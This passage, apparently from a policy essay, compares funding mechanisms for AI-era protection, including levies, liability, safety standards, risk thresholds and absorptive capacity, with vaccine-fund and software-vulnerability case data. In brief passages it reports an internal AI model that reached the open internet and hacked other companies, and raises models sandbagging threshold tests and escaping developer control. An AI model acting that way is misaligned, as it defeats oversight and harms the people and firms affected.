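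Customers could bear much of the burden if the law required only a small minimum, but a one-to-one rule is too large for that. In Gan's reference case, a lab uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. To reach one-to-one without cutting capability research, it would have to stop serving customers. If it protected customers instead, capability and safety would get 27.5 per cent each. Gan finds that each extra unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so capability research eventually becomes the less harmful place to cut. In the baseline, that point comes once customers are giving up about a third of their services, whatever they could do with the compute later.

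Enforcement depends on inspection and the size of the fine. According to Gan, companies that rent out computing power can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. The Institute for Progress reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use AI chips. For a domestic law, the AI Futures Project would rely on outside auditors with the same access as employees. The evaluation group METR already has such access at Anthropic. If breaking the rule saves a company $5 billion and auditors catch half of all offenders, the fine must exceed $10 billion to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average.

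### A levy paid into a public fund

A company can't avoid a levy by labelling ordinary work as protection, because it no longer chooses how the money is spent. It may still try to reduce the amount on which the levy is charged. The American vaccine injury programme shows how a levy works over several decades, though it funds compensation, a form of protection spending that repairs harm after it happens.

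Congress created the programme in 1986, fearing that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). People who believe a vaccine has injured them must generally go to the programme before they can sue. Officials called special masters decide the cases, and awards come from a trust fund. An excise tax on each dose pays for the fund, and manufacturers can pass the tax on in their prices. The rate is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) dose is taxed $2.25.

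The fund held $4.70 billion on 30 November 2025, according to *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025). Spending was $207 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs the programme. At that rate, the balance would last nearly 23 years. In the first two months of the 2026 fiscal year, the fund earned more from investments ($30 million) than from the tax ($18 million).

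Since 1988 people have filed about 30,000 petitions. The programme has decided 26,670 of them, and almost exactly half of those led to compensation. It has paid out about $5.6 billion. HRSA says about one person received compensation for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its own figures give nearly two. About 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

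The money has lasted, but the programme is slow. Cases take two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 were waiting in September 2025. The law allows only eight special masters, although yearly petitions have risen by 62 per cent in a decade. Lawyers' fees and costs, which the fund also pays, rose from 9 per cent of spending in 2015 to 31 per cent in 2025. A law that creates a fund should also let the staff grow with the workload.

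The tax is also a poor guide to risk. Based on distribution figures, the tax on flu vaccines would have come to about $246,000 for each successful petition between 2006 and 2024, compared with nearly $2 million for MMR vaccines. Differences in award size may explain part of the gap, but a manufacturer that makes a safer vaccine still pays the same 75 cents, because the tax was never meant to reflect risk.

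New products can go uncovered for years. Congress has to pass a tax on each new vaccine before the fund can compensate anyone for it, and it still doesn't cover Covid vaccines, whose claims go to a separate programme for emergency products. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that this programme had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible by June 2026, though some people had not sent the required records. An AI levy that listed particular models would always be out of date, so it should apply to something broader, such as all computing above a set amount.

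The U.S. Code's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund* has a clause worth copying, which stops any more tax money from entering the fund once anyone has spent from it on something the law doesn't permit. A legislature could still change the clause, but it can't quietly use the fund for something else, as happened to the American Prevention Fund.

The closest AI equivalent of a tax on doses may be a tax on chips or computing time. Gan notes that Jones raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Americans spent $219 billion on AI computing in 2025, so a 1 per cent levy would have raised about $2.2 billion if spending had stayed the same. That equals two thirds of the federal budget for non-defence AI research. Matching computing spending dollar for dollar would require a 100 per cent levy, so most realistic levies would fund protection but fall far short of the principle's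 ratio.

### Matching from general taxation

If taxpayers match private development, companies face no extra cost, so the rule gives them no reason to move abroad. Public funding makes sense for protection that helps everyone, such as disease surveillance. But it doesn't change the companies' incentives, because they keep the profits of a risky product while the public pays to guard against it.

The cost would be large and hard to predict. Matching American public research and private AI investment would take $112 billion a year, or about $330 per American. If the rule were based on computing costs instead, the amount would have more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, because it would depend on investors' decisions rather than Congress's. A finance ministry would almost certainly insist on a cap. The money would also need approval in every annual budget, unlike revenue from a levy that the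 law reserves for a fund.

### Liability and insurance

Liability, unlike a ratio, makes a company pay according to the harm it causes rather than what it spends. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. If the law makes it buy full insurance, the premium will be about $100 million plus the insurer's costs and profit. A safety measure that halves the risk saves the company $50 million a year, so it will pay $40 million for one. No official has to decide what counts as protection. If the company had a fixed budget of $10 billion, a one-to-one rule would make it spend $5 billion on protection. If the chance of damage were 1 in 10, the premium would be about $10 billion and the one-to-one rule would require too little.

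Liability works best when harms are frequent enough to price and victims can prove who caused them. It works badly for rare disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance can cover damages that the company can't, but only up to the amount the insurer can pay.

Proving a claim is also difficult. In an ordinary court, someone injured by a vaccine would have to show both that the vaccine caused the injury and that the manufacturer was at fault, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. The vaccine programme doesn't require proof of fault. Someone harmed by a cyberattack would probably find it even harder to show which company's model the attacker had used.

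Liability can also drive a product off the market, which is why Congress shielded vaccine makers. That would be a serious loss for a vaccine, but it may be the right result for an AI model whose owner can't insure it. Liability raises no money for shared defences such as wastewater monitoring, but a matching rule could.

### Safety standards

A standard requires a company to achieve or do something specific, such as testing each model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. If a company can meet the standard cheaply, it doesn't have to spend more to reach a ratio. If meeting it costs three times the development budget, the company still has to meet it or keep the model off the market. For known dangers with a reliable test, a standard is clearly better than a spending ratio.

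Companies wrote most existing AI standards for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with published policies. These policies describe levels of capability, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, at which the company should take extra precautions. Laws in California and New York now require frontier companies to publish such policies, but the Institute for Progress says neither law would have forced OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models got onto the open internet and hacked other companies. A rule requiring companies to match their spending on new technology with spending on protection wouldn't have revealed the incident either.

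Standards work poorly where nobody yet knows what to require. Researchers can't write a test for an unsolved problem, and a company has little reason to fund basic research that no standard requires. A reserved budget is better suited to that research.

The most ambitious standard would limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project describes a rule under which outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which might be capped at, for example, roughly 1 per cent a month. Companies would get credit for anything that lowered their risk, including using slower but safer methods. But if three companies each ran a risk of 1 per cent a month, and those risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. The estimates would also depend on judgement, so companies could lobby to lower them and a hostile government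 could use them to punish a firm it disliked. The group concedes that a compute minimum is harder to abuse this way.

### Shifting resources at a risk threshold

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The Institute for Progress responded by proposing a conditional rule, under which the government would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set a risk threshold for them. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute out of that research.

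Those resources could go to making AI safer, helping society withstand its effects, or spreading existing AI more widely. A company could therefore comply by serving more customers, without spending any more on protection, though it would still have slowed the dangerous work. The Institute for Progress does want some public spending before any threshold is reached, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI and $80 million a year for an early-warning system for pathogens.

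Compared with matching, the proposal costs companies little if the danger never appears. It also doesn't affect the many AI projects unrelated to automated research, while a one-to-one rule would require the same rate of protective spending for a program that reads X-rays as for one that designs its own successor. This is an advantage, particularly for someone who thinks the risk is small.

It is hard to know when to act. One possible trigger is an AI system that can cheaply break a widely used form of encryption, but the Institute for Progress offers its thresholds only as illustrations. It also reports that Anthropic's measurements suggest a recent speed-up in AI progress, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed none as of August 2026. People would therefore have disagreed then about whether a threshold based on the speed of progress had been met. Companies might also train their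 models to do badly on the tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this.

A trigger can come too late even if everyone agrees it has been reached. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months, so a company that took ten months to move its researchers would then face attackers with four times the ability. ptd proposes a trigger of 205 points on Epoch AI's index, which is 36 points above GPT-6 Astra. If danger doubles with every five points, which ptd calls a heavy simplification, AI would be almost 150 times as dangerous by the time the 25 per cent safety share applied. By the same scaling, an attack comparable to the most damaging AI attack so far, which ptd puts at $3 billion to $6 billion, would cost between $440 billion and $880 billion, about as much as the Chernobyl disaster.

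A law could set a small minimum now and a larger one once a threshold is reached. The AI Futures Project would start at around 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies used it all for capability research. The share would rise towards 25 per cent once auditors had found publication rules that produced useful safety work. By the time a threshold was reached, companies would already have safety teams and records of their compute use, and the government would have auditors who knew how to read those records.

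## Spending the money so that it protects

Matching today's AI spending dollar for dollar would raise protection spending about ninetyfold. The rough estimate given earlier for 2025 was $146.5 billion spent on developing generative AI and $1.6 billion on protection. Nobody could spend the extra $145 billion well in a single year, because there aren't enough trained people, laboratories or grant officers. This is probably the best practical objection to a one-to-one rule, and it applies even if protection is badly underfunded.

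### How much a field can absorb

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can use well in a given time, given its people, equipment and institutions. Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year and can expand its useful work by 40 per cent a year as it trains people and builds laboratories. A matching rule then gives it $10 billion a year. The field can use $1.4 billion well in the first year and about $2 billion in the second, but it can't use the full $10 billion until the seventh. Over the first six years it receives $60 billion and can use about $23 billion. The other $37 billion goes unspent, funds weak projects or raises the salaries of people already in the field.

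Diminishing returns are a separate problem, in which each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Suppose the first $100 million a year of disease monitoring prevents 1,000 deaths, and each further $100 million prevents half as many as the last. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the seventh $100 million is still worth spending because it prevents about 16 deaths, but the eighth is not because it prevents only about eight. A rule that required $2 billion of monitoring would spend the last $1.3 billion to prevent about 16 deaths in total. A ministry that lacks the capacity to spend the money now can save it for later, but if returns have fallen this far, it should spend the money on something else.

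AI safety research is short of capacity. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size, estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. At that growth rate, about 40 per cent a year, the field would take more than 13 years to expand ninetyfold. If those 1,100 people had to spend $146.5 billion in a year, each would have to spend $133 million. AI tools may let each researcher do more, but people still have to check the results.

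Grant-makers give different accounts of what limits their spending. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the largest charitable funder of AI safety, concluded that it had spent too slowly on technical research in 2024, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes much smaller grants, appealed for donations in 2023 because it had more good applications than money. Both accounts are plausible, since a small fund can run short of money while a large one runs short of people to judge proposals. If one grant officer can assess $20 million of grants a year, a $2 billion programme needs 100 of them, and many people qualified for that job could be doing the research instead.

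Equipment can be scarce too. OpenAI's disbanded safety team had only about 25 people, but by most accounts it could have used far more chips than it got. So even a field with few researchers may be able to use a lot of extra money, until each researcher has enough computing power.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

There are much better figures on where the work gets stuck in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. The table shows its progress by 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026).

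| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 629 |

Counts of the fixes differ. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that another count gives 629 because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Maintainers had therefore fixed 4 or 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, depending on the count used.

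The backlog of unfixed reports grew from about 1,500 on 22 May to almost 4,460 in November. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's figures for the May date, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97. Between then and November they received about 150 reports a week and fixed about 23. The backlog overstates the danger somewhat, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of the flaws aren't real. Many reports were also only a few weeks old, and the share that maintainers had fixed doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent.

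More searching would do little good at the moment. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger on 8 September and 2 November. In those eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed, while the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has a reason to be harsh, and Anthropic updates the ledger in irregular batches. Still, the rise in duplicates is a sign of diminishing returns, because each one means that somebody paid to find a flaw that was already known.

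There is a shortage of people who can check and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate what its models find. The service lets maintainers ask for scans and sort through the results themselves, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. Six were real but minor, and 19 weren't vulnerabilities at all, so checking those 19 took time he could have used for repairs.

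In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra searching for flaws eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws reported. Open-source maintainers fix far fewer than half, so a grant to pay maintainers would probably prevent more harm than a grant for another scanner.

Companies with paid security teams have moved much faster. Anthropic reported in its first update on Glasswing that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The public ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits these repairs. Careful checking also helps. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that verifies every flaw and sends maintainers a proof they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. They might not fix as large a share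 of 5,000 reports, but the gap between 80 and 12 per cent is a good reason to pay for checking before sending reports.

### Protection that can take large sums

Supporters of a large protection budget can reply that most protection is easier to buy quickly than safety research. Factories already make respirators, and the United States has several hundred thousand heating and ventilation technicians who could install better air filters. A reusable respirator for every American would cost about $10 billion, at an assumed $30 each. Cleaner air in the country's roughly 130,000 schools would cost $6.5 billion, at an assumed $50,000 per school. A government would pay less if it spread the orders over several years, because a sudden rush pushes up prices, as it did for masks in early 2020.

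Disease surveillance could also grow quickly. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the American wastewater system covers about 42 per cent of the population and has given four to seven days' warning of a surge in cases. It mostly looks for known pathogens, so it can't detect a new or engineered one. Machines that sequence all the genetic material in a sample could detect one. Laboratories already use these machines, but not on a national scale.

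Vaccine manufacturing is a third candidate, since capacity takes years to build and was the slow step during Covid. Scientists designed vaccines within days and regulators approved them within months, but making enough for the whole country took about another year.

This reply supports budgets several times larger than today's, but not one-to-one matching for AI. The respirators and school filters would be a one-time cost of $16.5 billion. Even with the $31 billion a year that the World Bank and the World Health Organization wanted for pandemic preparedness, the first-year total is less than a third of $146.5 billion. These measures also protect mainly against disease. A government could fairly count some of them as protection against the risk that AI helps someone make a pathogen, but air filters wouldn't help if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

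### Starting from needs

A government can list the protection it needs and add up what each item costs, instead of starting from a ratio. The White House did this for pandemics in September 2021. Its plan came to $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines and $11.8 billion for treatments. Congress never provided most of the money, so a careful costing doesn't guarantee a budget. But it does let critics challenge particular items, which they can't do when a ratio sets only the total.

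The Apollo Program for Biodefense is a longer-running list of needs, with 15 technology priorities and a rough cost of $10 billion a year for ten years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, published it in January 2021. The priorities include vaccines prepared in advance for the main families of viruses, better protective equipment, and buildings that limit the spread of disease.

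The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July update, makes AI the sixteenth priority and names six areas for investment:

- disease surveillance and forecasting
- diagnostics and the discovery of treatments
- tools for tracing a pathogen to its source
- marks that identify AI-generated genetic sequences
- secure testing of AI models before release
- screening of DNA orders and automated laboratories

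The Commission wants governments to share this work with industry and international partners. Its most useful point is that the data, test facilities and experts have to be in place before a crisis, so a government has to pay for absorptive capacity early. But the update doesn't cost or rank the six areas, so a minister with half the money couldn't tell what to leave out.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, the Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, is more specific about who would do the work. The idea behind its title is that an enemy has less reason to release a pathogen if the country can detect it, trace it and recover quickly. The table lists some of its main proposals.

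| Measure | Who would deliver it | Target or test |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater monitoring for unknown pathogens | private firms, on contracts of five to ten years | all American monitoring sites within five years |
| Rapid genetic sequencing | a network of private laboratories | next-day results at sites covering 80 per cent of the population within five years |
| Reserve of laboratories, computing power and drug factories | companies that promise a share of their capacity, perhaps 10 per cent | regular exercises that time how fast production grows |
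| Emergency drug trials | hospitals with more than 100 beds, under a new federal authority | published times for signing contracts and enrolling the first patient |

The recommendations generally lack cost estimates, but the proposed biotechnology reserve has a precedent with known costs. Since 1951, American airlines have promised aircraft to the military for emergencies in return for steady government business. The government has called on them three times. The airlines' contracts were worth $2.1 billion in 2023 and $737 million in 2024. Much of that money paid for ordinary flights, so keeping aircraft available for emergencies cost less than those totals. A biotechnology reserve could work the same way if the government has enough regular business to offer drug companies.

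Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose paying for monitoring through a trust fund with guaranteed money, matching grants for states and automatic payments once an outbreak passes a set size. Guaranteed money would help firms hire and invest, because they would know it was coming. The fate of the Prevention and Public Health Fund suggests that Congress might still divert money from the trust fund. Long contracts offer some protection, since cancelling a signed contract is harder than cutting uncommitted money.

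It may be better to begin with a shorter list. In 2025, a CSIS working group started with biological risks that the government could reduce quickly, then searched earlier reviews for practical measures. According to The Republic of Agora (2026), which republished the group's report, the group also wants a White House office with authority over biodefense budgets across the government. Without that authority, each agency would control its own spending, and a ranked list would have little effect.

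### Ranking the measures and releasing the money

A ministry can use needs-based costing inside a matching rule, with the ratio setting how much money is available and the list deciding how to spend it. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. List the harms, including accidents, with a rough probability and loss for each.
2. Cost the measures against each harm, and name who would deliver them and how many trained people they need.
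3. Rank the measures by the risk they reduce per dollar.
4. Release the money in stages, starting with small trials.
5. Test the results with exercises that an outside body runs.
6. Move money from measures that fail to the next ones on the list.

The invented figures below show how the ranking works.

| Measure | Cost, $ million | Expected harm prevented, $ million | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
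| Paying maintainers to check and fix known software flaws | 100 | 600 | $6 |
| Wastewater monitoring | 200 | 800 | $4 |
| Respirator reserve | 150 | 450 | $3 |
| Training safety researchers | 50 | 100 | $2 |
| Searching for more software flaws | 100 | 50 | $0.50 |

With $500 million, the ministry should fund the first four items on its list. If a matching rule required it to spend $600 million, it would also have to fund the search, spending $100 million to prevent $50 million of harm. It would do better to save that money. The ministry should repeat the ranking every year, because the maintainers might have cleared their backlog by then, which would move searching up the list.

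The ministry also has to allow for overlap between protections. If respirators and vaccines would each halve the deaths from a pandemic, together they would probably prevent about three quarters of them, not all. Once the ministry has bought one, the other would prevent only half as many deaths as it would have alone.

Harm prevented is the hardest column to fill in. For rare disasters, the ministry can use a break-even test like RAND's. Even so, basic research will usually rank below respirators, because nobody can say how much risk a research project will remove. A sensible ministry would set aside part of the budget for research and judge it differently, for example by whether other scientists can reproduce the results and whether developers use them.

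Releasing money in stages limits how much is lost if a project doesn't work. Suppose the ministry plans to spend $200 million on wastewater monitoring. It could release $40 million to equip a fifth of the sites, then have an outside team put a harmless genetic marker into the sewage at unannounced locations. If most of the sites report the marker within three days, the ministry releases the next $80 million. If they don't, the operators get one chance to fix the problem before the remaining money goes elsewhere.

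The order of the stages matters too. In a 2020 contest, a computer program traced engineered DNA to the right laboratory in 82 per cent of cases. But such programs can identify only laboratories whose work is in their data, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public collections. The first payment should therefore go towards a secure reference library, because better software would have little data to draw on until the library exists.

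Whoever runs a programme shouldn't also decide whether it passed, and exercises are more informative if nobody can prepare for the exact test. A hospital that receives a security grant could have the same AI model attack a copy of its network before and after the funded work, which would cost very little at current prices. For emergency drug trials, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the health department to publish how long each step takes and what it will do about delays.

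Many annual budgets discourage this procedure, because officials lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that American federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that computing projects bought in that week were of lower quality. A one-to-one rule with an annual deadline would probably cause the same rush. The rule could instead count money paid into a protected reserve towards the ratio, provided it is spent within, say, five years. Without a time limit, a company could comply indefinitely by moving money between accounts.

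### Signs of failure

A programme that releases money in stages should have an unspent balance, but the auditor should worry if the balance keeps growing while trials start late or their results never appear. Spending the money quickly can be just as bad. If a field's budget doubles in a year while its staff grows by 10 per cent and its equipment hardly changes, most of the new money has probably gone on higher pay for the same people.

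Renamed projects are easier to spot if the ministry keeps the old descriptions. An auditor can then compare this year's protection projects with last year's development projects and look for the same staff doing the same work under a new title. A sudden jump in protection spending just before the deadline is a good reason to check for renaming.

The most common failure may be to report dollars, grants and meetings but no results. Even a count of results can mislead if it covers the wrong step. Anthropic's 37,966 findings measure searching, but users are safer only once a maintainer writes a fix and they install it. An annual report on software protection should show how many known flaws are still open, how long they have been open and how many computers have the fixes.
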